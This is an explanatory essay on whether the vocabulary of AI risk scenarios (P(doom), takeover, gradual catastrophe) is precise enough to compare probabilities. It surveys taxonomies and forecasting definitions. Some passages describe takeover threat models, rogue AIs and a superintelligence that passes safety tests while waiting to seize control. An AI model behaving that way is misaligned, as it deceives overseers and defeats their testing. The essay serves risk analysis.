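# Comparing Scenarios of Advanced AI: Whether the Shared Vocabulary Is Precise Enough

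## What it takes to compare two AI scenarios

An AI scenario describes how advanced artificial intelligence might develop and what would result. Most scenarios have a short name, such as "takeover", "loss of control" or "take-off", and people who study AI risks use these names as a working vocabulary. Many of them also attach probabilities to the names. For instance, "P(doom)" is an informal term for the probability a person gives to AI causing a catastrophe, and people often state it without saying which catastrophe they mean or by what date.

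*Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (2023), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, lists eight estimates of AI risk, from 2% for the computer scientist Scott Aaronson to more than 90% for Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI. If the estimates refer to different events, some of that spread comes from wording rather than disagreement about the future. The post notes that one estimate, Holden Karnofsky's 50%, answers "a somewhat related question", but doesn't specify how closely the other seven match. To judge whether two such estimates can be compared, a reader needs a few concepts and a standard of precision.

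### The basic terms

The usual definition of a scenario comes from climate research. The IPCC (2023), the United Nations panel that assesses climate science, defines a scenario as a plausible description of how the future may develop, based on a coherent set of assumptions, rather than a prediction or forecast. An AI example is Take-Off, one of the five scenarios in the UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026). In this scenario, AI outperforms expert humans at virtually all cognitive tasks by 2030, and "misaligned" systems, which pursue goals their makers did not intend, pose severe risks.

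An outcome is the end state that a scenario reaches, such as human extinction or lasting prosperity. A pathway is the chain of causes that leads to it. Extinction could follow from rival companies skipping safety tests and releasing a system that turns against people, or from a terrorist group using AI to design a lethal virus. A researcher who studies only the first pathway will report a lower probability of extinction than one who counts both. A single scenario can also have several outcomes. *Advanced AI possible futures*, by the European think tank CFG, has five core scenarios, each of which splits into two paths with separate endings. Anyone asking about the probability of one of these scenarios has to say whether they mean the shared beginning or one of the two endings.

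The word "scenario" has no settled use. Convergence Analysis, an AI strategy research organisation, defines an AI scenario as a possible pathway of development and deployment, at any level of detail. One scenario may describe each year's events, while another may name only the kind of system that first transforms society. Adding an event to a description can only lower the probability that all of it comes true or leave it unchanged. So if one researcher gives a probability for "takeover" and another gives one for a detailed story about a takeover in 2031, the second should be lower even if the two researchers agree about everything. People's intuitions do not reliably follow this rule. The psychologist Philip Tetlock (2015) discusses the "seductive power of scenarios" in *Edge Master Class 2015*, using an experimental design in which half the participants read one description, half read another,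 and each group judges how probable the outcome is.

A taxonomy sorts scenarios or risks into classes by a stated principle, and scholars have published many. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, an OECD working paper (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), sorts futures by whether technical progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates.

A partition is stricter. It is a list of scenarios that do not overlap and together cover every possible future, so their probabilities sum to 100%. For example, a partition could have three scenarios: no AGI before 2100, AGI before 2100 and humanity extinct by 2100, and AGI before 2100 and humanity still alive in 2100. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is an AI system that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work, though the threshold differs by source.

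Conditional probability is the probability of one event on the assumption that another happens. To get it, divide the probability that both happen by the probability of the assumed event:

P(extinction given AGI) = P(AGI and extinction) / P(AGI)

Someone who gives a 60% probability to AGI before 2100, and 6% to AGI followed by extinction in the same period, has a conditional probability of extinction given AGI of 10%. Either 6% or 10% could answer the question "how likely is extinction from AI?", depending on whether the speaker assumes that AGI arrives. Forecasters often ask for the conditional probability. Between May 2022 and October 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute experimented with "conditional trees" for AI, which are sets of questions that link a distant outcome to earlier events.

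### Who uses these terms

Five groups use this vocabulary for different purposes. Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, use scenarios to work out how a catastrophe could happen and what would prevent it. They publish much of their thinking on forums such as LessWrong. Academics who study existential risk use scenarios to classify the ways humanity could go extinct or permanently lose most of its potential. Machine-learning researchers, who build the systems, encounter scenarios mostly in surveys, where they use them to state how dangerous they expect their field's work to become. Forecasters turn scenarios into questions with a deadline so that they can score the answers afterwards. Some of them are "superforecasters", people with a measured record of unusually accurate short-term forecasts. Government foresight teams use scenarios to check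 whether a policy would work in several possible futures.

The groups also have their own terms. Convergence Analysis, writing for the forum audience, uses "threat model" for a scenario that ends in an existential or catastrophic outcome and "theory of victory" for one that averts it. The Government Office for Science uses neither term. It builds its scenarios from "critical uncertainties", the factors its staff and advisers judged most influential and least settled.

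### Five tests of "precise enough"

The tests below were devised for this comparison and are not taken from a published standard. Each addresses a different way a shared name can mislead readers.

1. Two informed readers who watched the same future unfold would file it under the same name.
2. No future fits two of the names at once.
3. Every possible future fits at least one of the names.
4. Whoever gives a probability states the date by which the event must happen and the conditions they assume.
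5. The number is the probability of the event that the name describes, and of no neighbouring event.

Forecasters have long had their own version of the filing test, called the "clairvoyance test": someone with perfect knowledge of the future should be able to answer the question without asking what it means. For Tetlock, a question passes if there is little room to argue afterward about which side was right. Lehner, Michelson and colleagues point out in *Using Inferred Probabilities to Measure the Accuracy of Imprecise Forecasts* that research on forecasting effectively covers only forecasts this clear. Ordinary words can easily fail the test. In 2016 Michael Dickens and Buck Shlegeris bet on whether, by the end of 2021, a restaurant would regularly sell an item made mainly of a cultured animal product for less than $100. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* recounts that, near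 the deadline, an arbiter had to decide the bet because "regularly", "sell" and "restaurant" all needed interpretation. The term "AI takeover" is even less precise, since it includes nothing as concrete as a price.

Tetlock describes a trade-off between rigour and relevance. Questions that resolve cleanly tend to be small, while policymakers care about large matters, such as the stability of the Eurozone, that can't be entered in a forecasting tournament as they stand. AI takeover and loss of control are also large matters of this kind. Tetlock proposes asking a cluster of small, resolvable questions, each of which should shift opinion on the large one a little, though he conceded in 2015 that nobody had yet done this systematically on a large scale. He also mentions a substitute that takes less work, from Drazen Prelec of MIT, in which forecasters predict what a panel of experts will conclude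 at a set date. The question then has a definite answer, but the panel still has to interpret a vague word such as "takeover".

The probabilities of overlapping scenarios cannot simply be added. The Government Office for Science says that its scenarios are not mutually exclusive and that the real future will include elements of each, or move from one to another. Suppose a reader gives 30% to Slow Burn, in which AI progress slows and disrupts less than expected, and 40% to Open Frontier, in which progress slows but disruption is still significant. The chance that at least one of them happens is 30% plus 40% minus the chance that both do. Without an estimate of the overlap, the result could be anything from 40% to 70%.

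A gap is harder to notice because it is a future that nobody thought to list. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano put at 46% the probability that humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of building powerful AI. He divided that into 22% for AI takeover, 9% for additional extinction risk and 15% for other failures such as a permanent dystopia. The remaining 54% covers every future that is not irreversibly messed up, including bad ones. A commenter on *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* objected to reading it as the chance of a good future, and gave the example of a dictatorship that AI keeps stable and in which one immortal person holds all political power. Such a world is going badly but may not be irreversibly bad, so a list with only "irreversibly messed up" and "good" would leave it out.

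Christiano's figure also shows why dates matter. His ten years start when someone builds powerful AI, so people who expect that in 2030 and in 2060 would be using the same sentence to forecast different decades. The Government Office for Science sets its scenarios in 2030, but it leaves out any policy intervention by the UK government so that officials can test policies against them. A probability for the Take-Off scenario as written would therefore be conditional on the government not intervening.

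### Planning needs less precision than arithmetic

A scenario set can fail several of these tests and still be useful for planning. When the Government Office for Science built its first set in 2023, it chose five uncertain factors and gave each two extreme outcomes, which made 32 combinations. The team removed those that were implausible or incoherent, which left 13, and experts then voted for the five they judged most diverse and informative. This is a sensible procedure for planning. If a transport department finds that its ten-year plan would fail in one of five very different worlds, it has learned something useful, even if the five overlap or leave out possibilities between them. But the vote dropped eight combinations that had passed the plausibility check, so the final list leaves out whatever probability those eight deserve.

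The Government Office for Science puts likelihoods outside the scope of its 2026 scenarios and holds that calculating probabilities cannot resolve deep uncertainty of this kind. Hobbs and colleagues assign no probabilities to their four classes and conclude only that the evidence is too thin to discount any of them. Teaching can also do without such detail. A lecturer can explain how a takeover might happen without saying by when it would happen or how many people would survive it.

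Arithmetic with probabilities requires more precision, and the requirements depend on the operation. Adding two probabilities gives the chance of either event only if the events cannot both happen. Subtracting from 100% gives the chance of everything else only if "everything else" includes every other possible outcome. Averaging several people's estimates requires that they all estimated the probability of the same event, by the same date and under the same assumptions.

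None of this would make people agree. Convergence Analysis cites a long-run tournament on existential risks, with results published in 2023, in which superforecasters and domain experts debated for months and their estimates still failed to converge. The organisation takes this as a reason to use scenario planning alongside forecasting. For comparing numbers, the case is only a reminder that people can differ widely about the future itself. Precise wording lets an observer distinguish that kind of disagreement from one about what words mean.

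### Two people who both say "20% AI takeover"

One phrase can cover many different scenarios. In an invented example, two people, A and B, both say there is a 20% chance of AI takeover.

By takeover A means any situation before 2100 in which AI systems seize control from people, whether or not anyone dies. A thinks that a quarter of such takeovers would end in human extinction by 2100. B uses the word for extinction itself and has assumed that AGI arrives: the 20% is B's probability of extinction by 2100 given AGI by then. B puts AGI by 2100 at 50%. Suppose also that A sees no route from AI to extinction except takeover, and B sees none without AGI. Their probabilities of extinction from AI by 2100 are then:

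A: 20% × 25% = 5%

B: 50% × 20% = 10%

A and B both put the chance of AI takeover at 20%, but A's figure implies a 5% chance of extinction and B's implies 10%. Someone who averaged the two statements would report 20%, when the average for extinction is 7.5%. Neither person has made a mistake or said anything they would consider misleading. Converting takeover to extinction requires each person's estimate of how likely a takeover is to cause extinction, which is 25% for A and 50% for B, and the phrase "20% AI takeover" includes neither number.

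The size of the gap also depends on which event A and B compare. Suppose A thinks AGI by 2100 is 80% likely and that takeover requires AGI. A's probability of extinction given AGI, which is what B estimated, is then 5% divided by 80%, or about 6%. B's is 20%, more than three times as high. If they instead compare the probability of any kind of takeover by 2100, A's is 20% and B's is unknown. B's is at least 10% if every extinction B has in mind involves a takeover, and it could be well above 20% if B also expects many takeovers that people survive. B could therefore be more or less worried about takeover than A.

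The same is true of published figures. *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* lists Christiano's estimate as 10–20%, after a remark about the risk of human extinction. Futurism quotes him giving that range on a podcast for an AI takeover in which many or most humans die, which is not the same as extinction. In the same interview he went up to about 50/50 for doom overall. His written breakdown gives 22% for takeover, regardless of how many people die, and 46% for an irreversibly damaged future. An editor compiling a table of P(doom) could enter 10–20%, 22%, 46% or 50% next to his name and quote him accurately each time.

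## Choosing a classification: attempts since 2002

Comparing AI scenarios requires deciding what makes two of them different. Two futures that reach extinction by different pathways, for example, count as the same scenario if only the outcome matters. Researchers have classified catastrophes by outcome, cause and speed of onset, and some have combined several of these features.

### Sorting by the ending

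The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, classified threats to humanity in general, with AI as one entry among many. He began with a grid of scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal). A stolen car is personal and endurable, a genocide is local and terminal, and an existential risk is global and terminal. He then divided existential risks into four classes:

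- A bang is a relatively sudden disaster, accidental or deliberate, in which Earth-originating intelligent life goes extinct.
- In a crunch, human life continues in some form but never develops into "posthumanity", meaning a civilisation that technology has carried far beyond the present human condition.
- A shriek is a posthumanity that achieves only an extremely narrow band of what is possible and desirable.
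- In a whimper, a posthuman civilisation drifts gradually and irrevocably until the things people value have all but disappeared.

These classes describe endings, so one cause can appear in several of them. Bostrom lists badly programmed superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people but with the wrong goals, among the bangs. In his example, an AI asked to solve a mathematical problem turns the solar system into a calculator, killing the person who asked. He also lists flawed superintelligence among the shrieks, where it takes over and carries out its faulty goals. The two are hard to distinguish because an AI that outlives humanity is itself intelligent life that originated on Earth, so the solar-system calculator doesn't meet the literal definition of a bang.

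The classes also leave out some futures, such as one in which people die out slowly over two centuries without ever becoming posthuman. That would be too slow for a bang, and it would not be a crunch because no human life would continue. Bostrom includes a catch-all, "something unforeseen", in each class, but it can only hold futures that meet that class's definition. The gap matters because he describes calculating the chance of success by adding up the probabilities of every way of failing and subtracting the total from one. This is valid only if every failure falls into exactly one class. Bostrom also concedes that nobody can tell which futures are shrieks without knowing what is desirable, so two readers with different values could classify the same future differently. He later offered an "improved classification scheme" in *Existential Risk*.

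The physicist Max Tegmark also sorted scenarios by their endings in his book *Life 3.0* (2017), which describes twelve possible futures. They include a libertarian utopia in which people and machines coexist under property rights, and a future in which humanity destroys itself before anyone builds superintelligence. Because the list includes good endings, it is closer to a partition than a list of disasters could be. But some of the boundaries depend on how people feel. In the "benevolent dictator" scenario, an AI runs society and most people approve, while in the "zookeeper" scenario, an AI keeps some people alive and they are miserable.

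*How It Could Go*, a longer list published by the organisation Globaia, is an interactive map of 26 futures, arranged by how much control people keep and how well they live. Readers can also add eight routes to an AI takeover. Globaia counts all 34 as futures in its summary, although a route could lead to one of the other 26. It also concludes that most of the scenarios involve surrendering control. That share depends on how the designers divided up the futures, so it is not evidence of how likely surrender is. If they had split one future with humans in charge into thirty variants, most scenarios would have involved keeping control.

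### Sorting by the cause

*Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2015), lists eight ways an AI system can become dangerous, classified by timing and cause. The system can become dangerous before or after deployment, and there are four possible causes: someone did it on purpose, someone made a mistake, something in the environment interfered, or the system changed by itself. If a hacker flips a sign in a medical AI's code so that it tries to maximise cancer cases, the system has become dangerous on purpose, after deployment. If a cosmic ray flips the one bit that kept a system friendly, the cause is environmental.

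Yampolskiy admits that most of the problems he lists could go into several categories, and says he put each where it was most likely to occur. His categories also group problems of very different severity. One category contains both IBM's Watson, which learned to swear from bad data, and a superintelligence that passes every safety test for years while waiting to take over. A reader could therefore learn almost nothing about the chance of catastrophe from a probability for that category.

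In 2018 Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger built a fifteen-cell grid from two other features. Chin (2025) summarises it in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*. One axis is the level of the AI (narrow, young or mature). The other is whose agency is involved: a human's, the AI's, the relationship between the two, many agents' or nobody's.

Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, objected that Yampolskiy's table assumes the creators of a system share one intention. When many companies build many systems for different purposes, there may be no such intention to classify. They replaced the table with a tree of yes-or-no questions about who is accountable for a harm to society:

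1. Is a unified group primarily accountable for the technology? If not, the harm is Type 1, diffusion of responsibility.
2. Did the creators expect a major impact on society? If not, it is Type 2, "bigger than expected".
3. Did they expect a substantial risk? If not, it is Type 3, "worse than expected".
4. Did they intend harm? If not, it is Type 4, willful indifference.
5. Were they mainly state actors? If not, it is Type 5, criminal weaponization. If they were, it is Type 6, state weaponization.

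The method comes from fault tree analysis, which safety engineers use to check that they have covered every way a system can fail. Each harm falls under one branch at each question, so the six types cover every harm without overlapping, as long as each question has a clear answer. Critch and Russell point out that an exhaustive classification can still be useless, such as one that sorts harms by whether they occur on a prime-numbered day of the month.

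Their tree still doesn't separate cases by outcome. Type 1 contains both the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms from several companies briefly wiped over a trillion dollars off the US stock market, and a story in which humanity may perish.

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) covers only futures in which all or almost all humans are killed, and classifies them by who, if anyone, intended the killing. The categories are unintentional omnicide and omnicide intended by states, institutions, individuals or AI systems. Because several of these could share the blame, the paper suggests putting each scenario into the first category that fits, in that order.

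This rule makes the categories exclusive, but it changes what their probabilities mean. If a government starts a war of extermination and an AI system joins in for its own reasons, the future counts as omnicide by a state. The probability of omnicide by AI therefore covers only cases where no state, institution or individual also intended it. A reader who took it as the total risk from AI that intends omnicide would underestimate that risk. The five categories are exhaustive only for killing, since Critch and Tsimerman leave out extinction through infertility or falling birth rates.

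*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) identifies four sources of catastrophe and matches each to a type of cause. Malicious use is intentional, AI races are environmental or structural, organisational risks are accidental, and rogue AIs are internal. The labels are close to Yampolskiy's four columns, but the two "environmental" categories are not equivalent. Yampolskiy used the word for things like cosmic rays and alien signals, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues use it for competition between companies or armies.

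### Sudden and gradual catastrophe

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh divides catastrophes by how they build up. The decisive hypothesis is that an abrupt, large-scale event caused by superintelligence leads to extinction or an unrecoverable decline. The accumulative hypothesis is that smaller AI-driven disruptions, such as disinformation, job losses and cyberattacks, weaken institutions over time until a triggering event causes a collapse from which civilisation can't recover. Kasirzadeh argues that discussions of existential risk have mostly assumed the decisive hypothesis and treated the harms in the accumulative one as a separate, lesser subject.

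The scenarios differ in more than speed. Kasirzadeh's accumulative catastrophe is gradual until the trigger, but the collapse that follows may be quick. Other writers use "gradual" for processes that need no collapse. Critch and Tsimerman cite a 2025 paper by Kulveit and colleagues on "gradual disempowerment", in which humanity slowly loses control of the large systems it depends on, such as politics, the economy and culture. Bostrom's whimper is also gradual, but it happens to a civilisation that has already become posthuman. A "15% chance of gradual AI catastrophe" could therefore refer to at least three different events.

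Gradual catastrophes are also hard to date. In one of Critch and Russell's stories, the world passes a point after which automated companies do more harm than good, but the change is so slow that people fail to organise against it in time. Two observers in that world could agree on every fact and still give dates ten years apart. A sudden catastrophe can be just as hard to predict, but people would rarely disagree afterwards about which decade it happened in.

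Chin lists sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks, alongside cyber offence, environmental risk, geopolitical risk and CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) risk. Instead of putting each in a single category, Chin describes it along seven dimensions:

- intent: intentional or unintentional
- competency: the AI succeeds at something people do not want, or fails at something they do
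- entity: humans, AI or a combination
- polarity: one agent or many
- linearity: a direct chain of causes, or feedback loops and cascades
- reach: whether the harm stays with those involved or spreads to others
- order: a direct effect or a consequence of an earlier effect

One dimension has three values and six have two, so there are 192 possible profiles. Two risks can share some features and differ on others, which a single set of categories cannot show. But people can disagree about each additional dimension. Chin describes CBRN risk as having "internalized" reach, meaning its consequences mostly fall on those involved in the activity. Another analyst could reasonably say the opposite, since most victims of a biological attack have nothing to do with making the weapon.

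### Merging the taxonomies: the AI Risk Repository

Some researchers have tried to combine the many schemes in use. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Risk Repository*, compare the confusion among these schemes to psychology's "jingle jangle fallacies", in which people use one name for different things or different names for one thing. "Privacy", for instance, can mean that a model doesn't leak personal data from its training or that a government doesn't spy on its citizens. Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland maintain the repository, a database of 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks. The December 2025 version added nine frameworks and about 200 risk categories (MIT AI Risk Repository, *Repository Update*, 2025).

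In April 2024, the team searched the Scopus database and seven preprint servers for English-language documents that combined a term for AI with words such as "framework" or "taxonomy" and "risk" or "harm". They also checked reference lists, followed later citations and asked experts for suggestions. This gave 17,288 unique records.

Two reviewers then screened titles and abstracts with ASReview, a program that learns from their decisions which records are likely to be relevant. One of their conditions for stopping was that the last 50 records contained nothing relevant. They never screened 9,343 records. The program's first model also failed to show the reviewers one of four papers that the team already considered essential, because it ranked the paper several thousand records further down. When the reviewers switched to another model, the paper appeared within the first two records.

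The team read 91 documents in full and accepted 43. Recommendations over the following year and a half brought in another 31. Only 21 of the final 74 came from the database search, so the collection depends heavily on citations and on which experts the team reached. The team also left out any document that covered only one category of risk, which would exclude a detailed classification of AI takeovers alone.

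Next, five authors copied the risks into a spreadsheet as the original authors had presented them. The team then sorted the entries using best-fit framework synthesis. They picked an existing taxonomy, tried to code the risks with it, and revised the categories where risks did not fit. They repeated this until all the relevant risks had a place.

Slattery and colleagues did this twice because they found two kinds of framework in the literature, one about how risks arise and another about the harm they do. For the first they started with Yampolskiy's table and revised it over three rounds. The resulting causal taxonomy records three things about each risk:

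- entity: whether a human or an AI causes it
- intent: whether it is an expected result of pursuing a goal
- timing: whether it occurs before or after deployment

Each also has an "other" option for mixed or unclear cases.

For the second, the domain taxonomy, the team started from a 2022 taxonomy of risks from language models by Weidinger and colleagues. They added a seventh area, AI safety, failures and limitations, to the original six. The domain taxonomy now has seven domains and 24 subdomains, up from 23 subdomains in MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Updates* (2024).

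The team could code 86% of the risks by cause and 87% by domain. AI systems were the cause in 42% of the coded risks and humans in 38%. Intentional and unintentional risks each made up 35%, while 62% of risks arose after deployment and 13% before.

One reviewer coded each risk in the repository, and the team has not tested whether outsiders would sort new risks the same way, so we don't know how often two readers would put the same risk in the same category.

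Merging the taxonomies lets a reader who finds "privacy" in two reports look up which specific risks each one includes. The repository also shows that individual frameworks cover an average of 8 of the 24 subdomains, and that only 7% include risks from several AI systems interacting, so an organisation that relied on one framework would probably overlook whole areas of risk.

### A catalogue of risks is not a partition of futures

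The repository can't be used to divide 100% probability among possible futures, and it isn't presented as a way to do so. Many of its risks can happen together. For example, a single future could include mass disinformation, job losses and an AI-designed weapon. Some entries also contain others, because the database counts both broad categories such as "privacy risks" and narrower ones such as leaking sensitive information. The repository covers only risks, so it leaves out futures in which AI goes well.

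A partition based on the domain taxonomy would have to classify futures by combinations of subdomains. If each of the 24 subdomains either causes serious harm by 2100 or doesn't, there are 2²⁴ combinations, or about 16.8 million. Every future would fit exactly one of them, even a future in which no subdomain causes serious harm, but nobody could estimate that many probabilities. A usable partition has to keep only a few differences that matter for a particular purpose.

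The repository's percentages are also easy to misread. The 62% for risks after deployment is the share of coded entries, so it would rise if twenty more frameworks listed the same deployment risk, even with no change in the actual danger. Slattery and colleagues say that the database does not capture how likely or severe the risks are, or how they interact.

### One case under several schemes

A test case shows how the schemes differ in practice. Firms hand more and more decisions to AI because competitors that do so are faster and cheaper. After some years, people can no longer take back control of those decisions, though nobody intended this outcome.

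Critch and Russell tell a version of this story, "The Production Web". Software companies sell AI assistants to managers, who find that the assistants can do nearly all of a manager's work. Companies that keep people in charge fall behind and close. The automated companies trade with each other until they no longer need anything from outside, and they start to use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen. By then people depend on them too much to stop them easily. The story can end in a shutdown followed by decades of hardship, a war between humanity and the companies, or extinction.

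The placements below apply each scheme's definitions to the bare test case. The placements for Critch and Russell and for Hendrycks and colleagues follow examples from their own papers.

| Scheme | Category for the test case | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Crunch, shriek or whimper | What kind of civilisation follows |
| Yampolskiy | After deployment, by mistake or independently | Whether the fault lies with designers or with how the systems interact |
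| Turchin and Denkenberger | Many agents or no agency | Whether a market counts as a set of agents |
| Critch and Russell | Type 1, diffusion of responsibility | Whether one company is mainly accountable |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | AI race | Whether competition is the main cause |
| Kasirzadeh | Closest to accumulative | Whether a triggering event causes a collapse |
| Critch and Tsimerman | None, or unintentional omnicide | Whether almost everyone is killed |
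| Slattery and colleagues, causal | Human or other, unintentional, after deployment | Whether the firms or their interaction with AI caused it |
| Slattery and colleagues, domain | Loss of human agency, or competitive dynamics | Which of the two a coder finds more relevant |

The case is easiest to place in the two schemes from 2023 that sort by cause, because its description is mostly about causes. Even in those schemes, a small change to the case can change its classification. Critch and Russell would call it Type 3 if one company had supplied all the management software and had expected no serious risk, and Type 4 if that company had known of the danger and carried on. People would have lost control to the same extent in the original case and both variants.

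The case does not fit either of Kasirzadeh's two types well. Control passes to AI gradually, but the economy may work better than ever, with no trigger or collapse. If people remained fed and housed but permanently powerless, many would call that an existential catastrophe, yet it matches neither definition as written.

Critch and Tsimerman count the case only if almost everyone is killed. They list a similar story under unintentional omnicide, in which robots become the main workers and voters, farming stops being profitable and most people starve. The machines also kill some violent protesters. Because they count an omnicide as intentional if an attempt to kill a few people ends up killing nearly everyone, the classification depends on hunger being the main cause of death. Someone living through these events might find it hard to judge whether it was.

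### Translating between the schemes

Most categories in one scheme do not correspond to a category in another, so people using different schemes cannot always convert their numbers. The test case is both Type 1 and an AI race, but each category also includes cases that the other does not. Critch and Russell's Type 1 includes a story in which employers and police use the same crime-prediction algorithm and trap innocent people in unemployment, with no race involved. AI races include military ones, in which states build weapons that could cause a Type 6 catastrophe.

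An estimate made under one classification can sometimes be partly translated into another. Type 5, in which criminals build AI to cause harm, is a form of malicious use. If two forecasters agree about everything and mean catastrophes of the same size by the same date, the probability of malicious use must therefore be at least as high as that of Type 5, and it could be far higher.

A full conversion requires extra estimates. Suppose someone gives a 10% probability to AI catastrophe by 2100 and divides it into 4% for Type 1, 1% for Type 5 and 5% for the other four types together. To find this person's probability of a catastrophe caused by an AI race, we need to know how much of each group involves a race. Suppose it's half of Type 1, none of Type 5 and a fifth of the rest:

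P(race catastrophe) = 50% × 4% + 0% × 1% + 20% × 5% = 3%

Without the first and last of those shares, the answer could be anything from 0% to 9%. The original forecast doesn't include them, and only the forecaster can supply them. The same problem affects schemes built on different principles. A 2020 survey asked researchers about scenarios that differ mostly in their causes, while the Five Worlds of the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak differ in their outcomes, so results from one can't be carried directly over to the other.

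### Whether the field needs a single scheme

There is a good case for keeping several taxonomies, because different ones suggest different interventions. Critch and Russell argue that a taxonomy is useful only if it reveals new risks or suggests helpful interventions, and that researchers should explore many. Chin links intentional risks to checks on who is using a model, and unintentional ones to studying the causes of past incidents. Chin also recommends mapping how AI agents interact when a risk involves many of them. A regulator deciding whom to hold responsible needs to know about causes, but that information would be little help to someone planning food supplies for survivors of a catastrophe.

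The objection is that people repeat the names without the definitions. A newspaper reader who sees "gradual catastrophe" or "AI race" next to a percentage is unlikely to know which taxonomy the term came from, and the article's author may not have had one in mind. Slattery and colleagues built their repository because they think inconsistent terminology hinders a coordinated response to AI risks. But it uses two taxonomies, because they found that causes and harms would not fit into one.

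The objection is convincing for probabilities but much weaker for prevention. Safety teams can use different taxonomies and still do useful work, since they don't have to add their categories together. But forecasters who want to compare probabilities need a single list of outcomes that don't overlap. They can still record causes as labels on each outcome. For example, a forecaster might assign 6% to human extinction by 2100 and add that a race between companies plays a part in half of that. The labels can overlap because only the probabilities of the outcomes have to sum to 100%.

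## Defining the catastrophe and the level of AI assumed

A probability of AI catastrophe depends on which outcomes count as a catastrophe and how capable an AI the forecaster assumes. Changing the definition of catastrophe can multiply the probability many times over, and changing the assumed level of AI can move a forecast date by decades.

### Extinction or lost potential

Philosophers who study existential risk define it broadly. Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that would either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which includes extinction, a permanent collapse of civilisation and an inescapable dystopia.

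The two definitions differ in whose future they cover. If AI systems replaced humanity and built a thriving civilisation, intelligent life from Earth would still have its potential, so this might not be a catastrophe under Bostrom's wording. Under Ord's wording, it would depend on whether "humanity" includes its successors.

Both definitions also require a comparison with the future that people could have had, and specialists make that comparison differently. In one survey, about 117 people working on long-term AI risk were asked how likely it was that the value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been" because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them wanted. Of these, 44 replied, and the median answer was 30%. One respondent pointed out that the phrase could describe a great future that might have been far better, or the destruction of the world, and gave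 20% as a compromise. Another answered 50% but added that on a narrow reading the figure would be more like 15%.

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) propose that "existential risk" should primarily mean the risk of human extinction. They argue that the public debate is mostly about extinction, and that people on both sides use its vocabulary loosely. Among the critics, the computer scientist Joy Buolamwini moves between lethal weapons, individual deaths and structural violence without clearly separating them. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, uses "existential threats", "doomsday scenarios" and "long-term risks" interchangeably. Among those who take the danger seriously, Yoshua Bengio appears to treat "catastrophic risk", "extreme risk" and "existential threat" as synonyms. Hendrycks and colleagues use both "catastrophic"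 and "existential" in their overview of AI risks without defining the difference.

The proposal would make numbers easier to compare, because two observers could hardly disagree about whether anyone is still alive, whatever their values. But it leaves out outcomes that many alignment researchers consider about as bad. As Swoboda and colleagues summarise it, the usual argument about AI with the wrong goals concludes that people could not regain control from a superintelligent system. For extinction to follow, the system must also have some reason to kill everyone and succeed. Someone who accepts the argument but doubts this further step would report a high probability of existential catastrophe under Ord's definition and a low one under the proposed one.

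"Catastrophic" can also refer to much smaller events. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 AI risks over three rounds in late 2025. Its examples of a catastrophic outcome were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks a more than 10% chance of causing such an outcome by 2030 if business continued as usual. A million deaths would be about one in 8,000 people alive today, and a financial crash could pass the second threshold without killing anyone. The Forecasting Research Institute used a much higher threshold in 2026. According to a Bloomberg article carried by the Greek site Insider.gr, it asked its panel about an AI catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population, or roughly 800 million people.

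### Putting numbers in the definition

The most careful attempt to define the outcome for a forecast came from an "adversarial collaboration", in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it over eight weeks in 2023 with 22 participants. Nine superforecasters and two domain experts were sceptical about AI risk. The other eleven, the "concerned" participants, were all domain experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism community.

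The institute first wanted a definition of existential catastrophe close to Ord's. After interviewing experts, it still had no satisfactory resolution criteria (the written rule that decides afterwards which answer was right) for an unrecoverable dystopia or the destruction of humanity's potential. It settled on extinction or "unrecoverable collapse". A collapse had to begin before 2100 and meet at least one of these conditions:

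- world GDP stays below $1 trillion a year, in 2022 dollars, for at least a million years without a break
- the human population stays below 1 million for at least a million years without a break

World GDP was about $100 trillion in 2022, so the first condition requires a fall of around 99%. The answers can't be scored, since that would mean waiting a million years. But the numbers define the same event for every forecaster, so the forecasts of two groups can be compared.

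The median forecasts for this outcome and two wider ones were:

| Outcome | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe, as defined above, by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% |
| More than 60% of humans die within a five-year period before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI has severe negative effects on humanity within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The third outcome included extinction, the population falling by half, and average life satisfaction below 4 out of 10. The groups' initial estimates for the first outcome were 0.10% and 25%, and weeks of argument barely changed them. Misunderstanding does not seem to explain this, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

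In the online discussion of the results, a commenter objected that the institute's definition captured only about a quarter of the existential catastrophe he expected from AI takeover. He saw no reason for the economy to collapse after a takeover and expected it to grow enormously. He also thought whoever was in power would probably keep some people alive. In one of his scenarios, AI systems seize the world by force and kill billions, but many people survive and receive perhaps a billionth of all resources. In another, AI systems gain legal rights, compete peacefully and gradually acquire most of the wealth and power. Neither scenario meets the institute's conditions, though he conceded that people might disagree about how bad the peaceful one is.

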